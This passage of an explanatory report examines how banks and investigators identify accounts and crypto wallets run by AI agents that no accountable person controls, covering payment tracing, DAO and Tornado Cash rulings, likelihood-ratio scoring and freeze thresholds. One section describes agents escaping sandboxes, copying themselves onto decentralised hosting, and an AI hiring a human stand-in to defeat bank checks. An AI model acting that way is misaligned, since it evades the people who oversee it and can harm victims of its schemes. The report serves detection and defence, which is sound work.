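The weather agent sends $7,500 a month to the same address, and FATF treats regular payments as a possible sign of control. If the address belongs to an exchange, the exchange should know which customer receives the money. But the recipient could be a lender or a charity that the agent has instructions to support. The investigator should check whether the recipient can also change the agent's instructions or have its host turned off.

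If the agent keeps its surplus or spends it on creating more agents, tracing the money won't identify anybody. But an owner may also take nothing out while a business is growing.

Any of these four inquiries may lead to another program. For example, a second agent might hold the key that can change the first, or the surplus might go to a smart contract. The investigator then has to ask the same questions about that program, and continue until they find a person or have no more leads.

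### Agents that nobody can shut down

Marino and Juels are more worried about agents getting wallets. They identify three new routes to harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In one example, somebody tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme through a smart contract. They argue that if the agent also runs on decentralised machines, there would be no way in principle to take down the agent or the scheme.

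This fits what Allen and colleagues say about wallets, and Juels is an author of both works. The danger comes from combining a wallet with hosting that no single operator can turn off. Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might launch one on purpose, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape its sandbox and copy itself.

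The evidence they cite suggests that models can do part of this. In one set of tests, AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to outside computers, such as renting a server, but they could not complete the process and had particular trouble with identity verification. This gives hosting companies a good reason to check their customers' identities, although the tests predate the newest models, and an agent could still use a company that doesn't ask for identification. Allen and colleagues leave open how to reliably detect and stop such an agent on decentralised infrastructure.

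An investigator should ask what "unstoppable" means in each case. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* uses the word for blockchain rules that nobody can change any more. An agent with fixed rules may still need a computer that somebody can turn off. To show that an agent has no controller, an investigator would need evidence that nobody can change its instructions or stop the computers that run it, that it pays for its own computing, and that no person takes the surplus in return for directing it. An investigator who can't find the answers to these questions hasn't shown that the agent has no controller.

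### Two court cases on "no controller"

American courts have not had to decide who is responsible for an AI agent of this kind, but two cases about blockchain services involved similar questions. In one, the court held an organisation with no formal leaders responsible for its actions, and in the other, the court found that nobody owned certain smart contracts.

#### Ooki DAO

The company bZeroX controlled software for trading on a blockchain. It transferred control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, and its founders advertised the move as a way to avoid American commodities law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, acted against the company and then sued the DAO for the same violations.

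Nobody appeared in court for the Ooki DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023 (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

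The judge had already found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, according to the district court's order. An unincorporated association is a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. The commodities law applies to associations as well as individuals (Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*), so the CFTC could sue the DAO as a "person". In the CFTC's view, people joined the association by voting with their tokens (Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*). The court imposed a penalty of more than $643,000. It also ordered the DAO's website to be shut down (Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person*, 2023).

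The CFTC called the Ooki DAO decision precedent-setting, but FATF considers its value as precedent limited because the DAO offered no defence. The case also did not test what a court would do if a DAO had no identifiable controllers, because Ooki DAO had them. Its founders still held voting tokens, could propose changes and, in FATF's account, kept control in practice.

#### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer like Samourai Wallet. The US Treasury sanctioned it for allegedly helping North Korea and others to launder money, and six people sued the Treasury. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit in November 2024 (*Van Loon v. TREA*).

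The Treasury had relied on a law that lets it block foreign "property". The appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)). Even their creators could not do either (600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024)). The court also held that the smart contracts were not contracts in the legal sense, since each had only one party (Inverse Condemnation's *Sticks bundle* (2024)).

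The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, but the criminal case against its co-founder Roman Storm continued (Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*). In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trials Mixed Verdict Implications for Developer Liability* (2025)). Prosecutors want to retry him on those charges, but the judge has postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 because Storm's motion for acquittal is still pending (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)).

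The two outcomes are compatible. The appeals court decided whether the government could treat the code as property. Storm's prosecution, as Allen and colleagues explain, depends on whether he ran a business around the code, not whether he wrote it. His supporters fear that courts won't maintain this distinction. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, argued that upholding his conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code somebody else misuses.

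The business around the code also left commercial records. Tornado Cash used a cloud service whose bank was in Manhattan, and prosecutors cited this to justify holding the trial in New York, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The defence replied that paying for the cloud service could not count as an act in aid of a conspiracy. The bills still linked Tornado Cash, whose code nobody could own, to the people who paid for its cloud service.

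The appeals court's reasoning depended on the code being unchangeable. The Treasury may still be able to sanction a smart contract that its developers can upgrade (Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*). FATF also counts the power to upgrade as a sign of control.

#### What the cases leave open

Neither ruling fits the weather agent well. The CFTC could sue Ooki DAO because people had joined it by voting, but an agent with no voters has no members to sue. Anybody could use Tornado Cash's contracts, but only the agent can use a wallet whose keys are sealed. A court that accepted the reasoning in *Van Loon* might therefore still find that such a wallet has an owner. *Van Loon* was also about code, so it would not settle who owns the money an agent has earned.

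### What remains visible when no controller is found

Even if nobody controls a program, its money usually passes through firms that people control. FATF advises authorities to focus on these firms, particularly stablecoin issuers and the exchanges that hold customers' cryptocurrency.

Stablecoins backed by ordinary money make up about 90% of the cryptocurrency in DeFi, according to FATF, and their issuers can often freeze them. Circle and Tether, two of the largest issuers, already do this when the authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. Marino and Juels's claim that nobody can freeze an account on a blockchain therefore holds for bitcoin in a self-custodied wallet, but not for the stablecoins that the weather agent earns. An issuer can freeze stablecoins without knowing who controls the wallet, and an owner who wants the money back then has a reason to come forward.

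Freezing stolen funds works only if it is quick. In April 2026, thieves whom investigators linked to North Korea took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service. About $75 million of this was frozen, and the thieves laundered the rest through another service.

An exchange can provide a name as well as freeze money. If the weather agent's $7,500 arrives there each month, the exchange can identify the customer who receives it to investigators with a court order. That customer could still be a stand-in, so the exchange should apply the same tests of knowledge, benefit and command as a bank. When a DeFi service has no known controller, FATF wants the exchanges and banks that deal with it to check the people who use it.

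Investigators can also follow money on the blockchain without knowing any names. Analytics firms look for wallets that act together and label those that belong to known businesses. Tracing is harder when a smart contract pools deposits from many users, or when the money moves to a newer blockchain that their tools don't cover.

Exchanges may become less useful to investigators as more sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. FATF warns that people may no longer need to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and an agent that earns and spends stablecoins has even less need to do so. If the weather agent stopped sending out its surplus, it might never use an exchange again. It would still spend $4,000 a month on computing, and an investigator could follow those payments to the companies or networks that keep it running.

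## Combining the evidence and choosing a response

An investigator who follows the weather agent's payments to its hosts may still not find a person. She will then have several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive, and will have to decide how strong they are together and what the bank or exchange should do about the account.

### Six traits and their innocent causes

The last column of the table gives the cost to a hidden controller, human or AI, of making the account look normal.

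| Trait | What it suggests | Commonest innocent cause | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software operates the account | Somebody should be able to explain who set it up | The customer gave her login to an AI agent or a budgeting app | Low, because software can imitate a person's timing |
| The agent has no delegation credential | Almost nothing, while few honest agents have one | Credentials are new | Low if issuers check only an email address, higher if they check the person |
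| The bank cannot confirm that the owner exists | A fictitious owner, or one who has died | Out-of-date records, or a customer without the usual papers | Moderate, because forgeries are cheap but a person whom the bank can reach independently is not |
| The owner fails the tests of knowledge, benefit and command | A stand-in | Poor language skills, illness, or a relative who handles the money | High, because the controller has to coach somebody and give up some money or control |
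| No human ever intervenes | A lapsed principal, or none by design | A neglectful owner whose software works well | Low for a changed setting, high for a visit to a branch |
| Nobody identifiable controls the wallet or program | A hidden controller, or none | An owner who wants privacy, or developers who gave up control to reassure users | Moderate, because somebody has to pose as the controller and answer questions |

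An account's records can look alarming for innocent reasons. In *DRN-6022672*, a complaint to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, an organisation identified only as B says it sent Santander a form in June 2025 to change the signatories on its account. B blames the wrong form for a 17-day delay. Santander then said it had no mobile number for any of the new signatories, and B says the bank later blocked the account. A reviewer who saw only the file would have found an organisation whose signatories the bank could not phone.

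### Why a trait that is costly to fake keeps its value

Hidden controllers can read about these traits too, so a bank should expect them to learn its criteria and adapt, while honest customers mostly carry on as before. Suppose 60% of accounts without an accountable principal show a certain trait, compared with 2% of legitimate accounts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. If the trait is very easy to hide, most hidden controllers will hide it. Once only 2% of their accounts show it, the ratio is 1 and the trait no longer helps the bank distinguish them from legitimate accounts.

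Now suppose hiding the trait costs $3,000 an account. A controller who expects to make $1,000 from each account would lose money by hiding it, so only controllers who expect to make more than $3,000 an account will do so. If the share of controllers' accounts with the trait falls from 60% to 40%, the ratio is still 20.

American banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000, a criterion that is easy to evade. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people who want to avoid a report split their deposits into smaller sums. Congress responded by making it a crime to split deposits for this purpose. A run of deposits just under the limit is now suspicious in itself, but a bank learns very little from the absence of large deposits.

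A digital bank in Hong Kong found a trait that is harder to hide. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by the territory's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes how the bank's staff examined the photographs that customers submit when they open accounts remotely or confirm their identity later. The same unknown person appeared in the images of several fraudulent account holders. In one instance, a similar vehicle, similar furniture or customers holding several phones linked more than 200 accounts. To avoid this across 200 accounts, a syndicate would have to put each customer in a different place with nobody else in view. This would be easier if AI-generated pictures could pass as live ones, so the bank has to keep checking that they can't.

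A high cost deters schemes that need many accounts more than it deters a controller with one valuable account. An AI system with millions of dollars and one bank account could afford to hire a convincing stand-in and share real profits with him. The bank would then discover the arrangement only if the stand-in made a mistake or told someone.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is an assumption. One account in 100,000 has no accountable principal, as at the bank with ten million accounts and 100 such cases. The account under review shows four traits:

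| Trait | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Software operates the account | 1.7 |
| The bank cannot confirm the owner | 50 |
| No human has intervened for two years | 15 |
| No money reaches a human | 5 |

The ratio of 1.7 is for an automation flag at a bank where software runs 60% of legitimate accounts, and the ratio of 15 allows for one owner in ten being neglectful. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 99,999 and multiplies them by all four ratios. The ratios multiply to 6,375, so the odds become 6,375 to 99,999, or a probability of about 6%.

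This calculation treats the traits as independent, meaning that a legitimate customer who shows one is no more likely than others to show the rest. But a retired man might have moved abroad to live with his daughter. The bank's letters go to his old address, he has changed nothing for two years, and his pension accumulates in the account. His move explains all three traits, so multiplying their ratios counts it three times.

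If the last three traits have a combined ratio of 300, instead of the 3,750 that multiplication gives, the ratio for all the evidence is 1.7 × 300, or 510. The probability then falls to about 0.5%.

Whole accounts make the difference easier to see. Assume that 24 of the 100 accounts without a principal show all four traits.

| | Traits independent | Last three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts without a principal that show all four | 24 | 24 |
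| Legitimate accounts that show all four | about 380 | about 4,800 |
| Probability that such an account has no principal | 6% | 0.5% |

#### When to freeze

Assume also that missing a case does 100 times as much harm as wrongly freezing an honest customer's account. If *p* is the probability that no accountable person is behind the account, then leaving it alone has an expected harm of 100*p*, and freezing it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Freezing is better when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%.

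At 6% the bank should freeze the account, and at 0.5% it should not. By the table's figures, freezing every account with all four traits prevents as much harm as 2,400 wrongful freezes would cause. It would wrongly freeze about 380 accounts if the traits are independent, but about 4,800 if they overlap, which is twice the harm it prevents. So the decision depends entirely on whether the traits are independent, and an investigator could easily assume they are without noticing.

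The bank can test most of this assumption without any confirmed cases. Nearly all its accounts are legitimate, so it can count how many show all four traits. If it finds about 400, the traits are close to independent among honest customers, and if it finds 5,000, they clearly aren't. The bank would still have to guess how many accounts without a principal show all four traits.

How much worse it is to miss a case than to freeze wrongly is also a guess. If missing a case were 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.1% and the bank should freeze in both cases. If it were ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 9% and the bank should freeze in neither.

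### Responses in order of severity

A milder response does less harm to an honest customer, so it needs less evidence. If limiting an account did a tenth of the harm of a freeze, the same formula would put its threshold at about 0.1%. If asking the customer a question did a hundredth of the harm, the threshold would be about 0.01%. The formula makes these thresholds too low because it ignores that milder responses also prevent less harm. A letter, for example, does not stop a payment. Still, a bank that isn't sure whether the probability is 0.5% or 6% can ask questions and limit the account while it finds out.

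| Response | What the bank does | Evidence it needs | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks who set up the software and what it may do | One trait, even with a common innocent cause | A few minutes |
| Limit | Lets software read the account but not move money, or caps payments | An unanswered question, or several traits that one innocent cause does not explain | She has to make some payments herself |
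| Delay | Holds an unusual payment while it calls the customer | Unresolved doubt, and a payment that would be hard to recover | A late payment |
| Freeze | Stops outgoing money, apart from essentials such as rent and wages | A probability above the threshold, after other attempts to reach the owner | Missed bills and lost business |
| Report | Sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities | The legal standard for suspicion | Her name goes into a government file without her knowledge |

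Limits such as the October restrictions on outside agents are already in use. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, White House AI adviser David Sacks suggested that banks wanting to limit agents give them read-only access, although he thought banks should support agents that customers had authorized. When monitoring at a large bank in the HKMA report detects suspicious behaviour, the bank chooses among reviewing the customer, making an internal report of unusual activity and placing controls on payments.

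The result of a human challenge can move an account across the threshold for a freeze. Suppose the probability that an account has no principal again starts at 0.5%, and half of such accounts fail the challenge. If only 2% of honest customers fail it, a failure raises the probability to about 11%. If 20% fail, as is plausible among customers who have been silent for two years, the probability rises only to about 1.3%, barely enough for a freeze. The bank should try another channel before it relies on such a result.

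In *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing software, recommends automating detection but leaving decisions such as asset freezes to people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main American regulator of national banks, takes a similar view of banks' own AI systems. Its November framework for examiners calls for closer oversight where the possible consequences are greater but sets no new requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). A bank could therefore let software send questions and require an employee to approve each freeze.

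Human review takes time, though, and software can empty an account in seconds. An automatic delay of a few hours would protect the money while an employee reviews the case. The delay would end unless the employee extended it, so an honest customer wouldn't stay locked out because nobody had looked at her case. Banks also need to plan how to reverse mistakes. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut down accounts quickly after unwarranted access and to restore them afterwards.

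A bank can report a customer to the authorities without first freezing the account. American agencies explained in October 2025 that a bank need not report a customer for splitting up cash transactions unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer did so to avoid a report, according to National Law Review's *Compliance Update* (2025). This standard requires suspicion of particular conduct, so a combined probability can't meet it alone. A forged passport might require a report even if the bank leaves the account open, but two years of silence would not without some sign of a crime.

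### What a bank may tell the customer

American banks must not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists, and some have treated this as a reason to tell customers nothing. On 2 September 2026, five federal agencies clarified in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that the law still allows banks to discuss the facts behind a report, such as the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists.

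The statement lists things that a bank can normally do:

- ask for documents about the customer and the purpose of the account
- ask why she made a payment, where the money came from, or who is at the other end of a transfer
- tell her that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud
- warn her about money-mule schemes, including one that she may be part of without knowing it

So a bank can tell the owner of the bicycle-parts shop that it has held three payments because it suspects fraud, and ask her who set up the software that made them. It can't tell her whether it has reported her. The warning about mule schemes is particularly useful for stand-ins, such as the student who handed over her login. She may not understand what she has joined, and she is the person most likely to know how the controller contacts her.

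The statement does not require banks to explain anything. But the law firm Sidley argues that a bank can no longer cite the secrecy of these reports as its reason for not answering an examiner or a customer's lawyer. Banks in other countries have to follow their own secrecy rules.

### How often honest customers lose their accounts

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, up from 45,091 in 2016/17, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a freedom-of-information reply from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. These figures include both proven fraudsters and people the bank only suspected. The FCA does not routinely count all account closures, as its reply *FOI12053* explains, and neither reply gives the number of mistaken closures.

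Complaints give only a rough idea. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, received almost 3,900 complaints about closures in the year to April 2024 and ruled for the customer in 36% of its decisions, according to Today in the Markets. Complaints stayed at about 4,000 the following year, but the ombudsman had not published a success rate for them, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

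If the 36% applied to all 3,900 complaints, about 1,400 customers won, or one for every 290 relationships that banks ended for financial-crime reasons that year. The real number of mistakes is probably much higher, because many people never complain. Applying 36% to all the ended relationships would give about 147,000 mistakes, which is probably much too high because customers with a good case are more likely to complain.

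A customer can also get compensation even when the closure itself was reasonable. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5936998*, Santander blocked Miss S's account during its checks and then closed it, while she repeatedly asked for her money. The bank admitted failings in its service and offered £300, which the ombudsman's investigator considered fair.

The HKMA report has the same gap. At one large bank, a machine-learning model moved a group of customers from medium to high risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though it is unclear whether that is 40% of the whole group or of those it investigated. The report does not give the number of customers the bank was wrong to drop, and a bank's decision to drop a customer is not independent evidence that the customer did anything wrong.

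The FCA wants banks to ensure their financial-crime controls do not cause unnecessary or overlong freezes, according to Financial Institutions News. Freshfields adds that the regulator expects banks to monitor automated decisions for bias against particular groups. Such bias is a risk when a bank combines traits. Recent immigrants are more likely to lack the usual papers and to struggle with questions in English, and old people are more likely to be silent and to leave their money to a relative. A score that treats these traits as independent will therefore repeatedly make its worst errors about the same people.

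### The privacy objection

The Cato Institute makes the privacy case against wider identity checks in an article on proposals to make AI companies identify their customers. It argues that records of who uses AI for what would be a valuable target for thieves. It also argues that security researchers, academics and journalists who knew they were being recorded might stop asking legitimate questions or switch to models outside the reach of American law.

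Cato also doubts that the checks would work. It says they would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because honest customers would answer truthfully and criminals would lie. Its main evidence is the Bank Secrecy Act, the American law that requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions. By Cato's figures, compliance in a single year cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

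The figure of 275 investigations understates the benefits because it leaves out other agencies and cases in which a report helped an investigation already under way. But even a hundred times as many would be few compared with 28 million reports, so Cato is right that collecting more information does not necessarily catch more criminals.

The best reply is that a bank can limit its checks to a few accounts. Cato itself accepts identity checks in narrow, high-risk cases, such as when an AI company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. In the worked example, the bank would question about 5,000 of its ten million customers, or one in 2,000, and it already has a file on each of them. It would ask who directs the account, not what customers read or ask a chatbot. It can also use tests that don't depend on honest answers, such as asking for a week's pause in payments,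 because a stand-in can't stop the hidden controller's payments by lying about who is in charge.

This reply is a much weaker defence of a rule that makes everyone register, such as a compulsory register of AI agents or wallets. It also doesn't remove the danger of theft, because 5,000 explanations of how people run their finances are still worth stealing. The bank can reduce that risk by noting how each customer passed and deleting any recordings or scans the law doesn't require it to keep.

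Digital credentials may also help if they let a customer prove one fact without handing over a whole document, though a bank would still need to know the customer's name. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list answers from September on how the American customer identification rule treats verifiable digital credentials.

### Testing a programme without confirmed cases

Banks in Hong Kong report large gains from AI-assisted monitoring. According to the HKMA, a global bank that monitors over a billion transactions a month cut false positives by 60%, detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, and roughly halved the time an investigation takes. If the first two changes apply to the same kind of alert, its likelihood ratio rose five- to tenfold. The digital bank that compared photographs detected 30% more mule accounts and had 25% fewer alerts from transaction monitoring afterwards. These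 are the banks' own figures, and the HKMA report gives no starting rates.

The banks also had known cases of money laundering to learn from. Nobody has a similar collection of accounts run by AI systems that no one answers for, so a bank has to find other ways to test whether it could detect one.

#### Planted accounts

After *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they set up real shell companies and emailed the world's internationally connected banks to ask for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks replied, offered accounts and properly identified the owners at nearly the same rates for all of them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports a partial exception, which is that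 banks refused more requests and left more emails unanswered when there were signs of terrorist financing.

A test should measure refusals and identity checks separately. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that hints of terrorism made firms less likely to offer an anonymous company but also less likely to follow the identification rules. Counting only refusals would have made the firms seem more careful.

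A bank could test its analysts by planting 200 accounts run by the same software, 100 with named owners who have been told never to respond and 100 with owners who respond normally. The analysts would not know which accounts are which. If they flag both groups equally often, they are detecting automation and not the lack of an accountable person. If they flag 60 of the 100 accounts with unresponsive owners, the true detection rate for such accounts is probably between 50% and 70%.

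The bank would need its regulator's agreement, particularly if the test involved false documents. Regulators also run their own tests. In July 2026 the FCA published the results of sending mystery shoppers to providers of basic bank accounts, which the nine largest British providers must offer to people who can't get another account. Staff often didn't mention these accounts until shoppers raised the subject, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice* (2026).

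Repeating a test shows whether the checks are improving. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) used *Global Shell Games* and its repetition in 2020–21, with more than 12,000 requests in all, to see whether untraceable companies had become harder to buy as the rules changed. But planted accounts test only the tricks the testers thought of, so a good result doesn't show that the bank would catch a controller who uses better ones.

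#### Known analogues

Accounts with lapsed principals are the most useful real cases for testing the checks. Every large bank has customers whose deaths it learned of months late, and a death certificate gives the exact date the account lost its principal. The bank can run its checks on the records from between the death and the day it found out, without any later information, and see how many of these accounts it would have flagged. It should concentrate on accounts where automatic payments continued.

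Confirmed mules can serve in the same way for stand-ins, and accounts opened with forged passports can do so for fictitious owners. The Hong Kong digital bank began with one mule case. Its staff examined the photographs, transactions and digital traces from that case to find features to look for elsewhere. There is no good analogue for companies designed to have no principal, so the bank has to rely on planted accounts for those.

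#### Audits of cleared accounts

A bank also needs to find out how many accounts it has wrongly cleared. The auditors did this for the SSA's telephone checks by visiting American pensioners. An audit has to use a stronger check than the original, such as a meeting in person, or it will repeat the original's mistakes.

Auditors should sample accounts that show all four traits in the worked example, because a random sample of 300 from all accounts would have only about a 0.3% chance of including even one without a principal. Among 300 accounts with all four traits, they could expect about 18 without a principal if the probability is 6%, but only one or two if it is 0.5%. If they met all 300 owners and found every one accountable, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, the threshold for a freeze.

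Auditors should check a sample of frozen and closed accounts in the same way. The share found to have an accountable owner is the error rate missing from both the British and Hong Kong figures.
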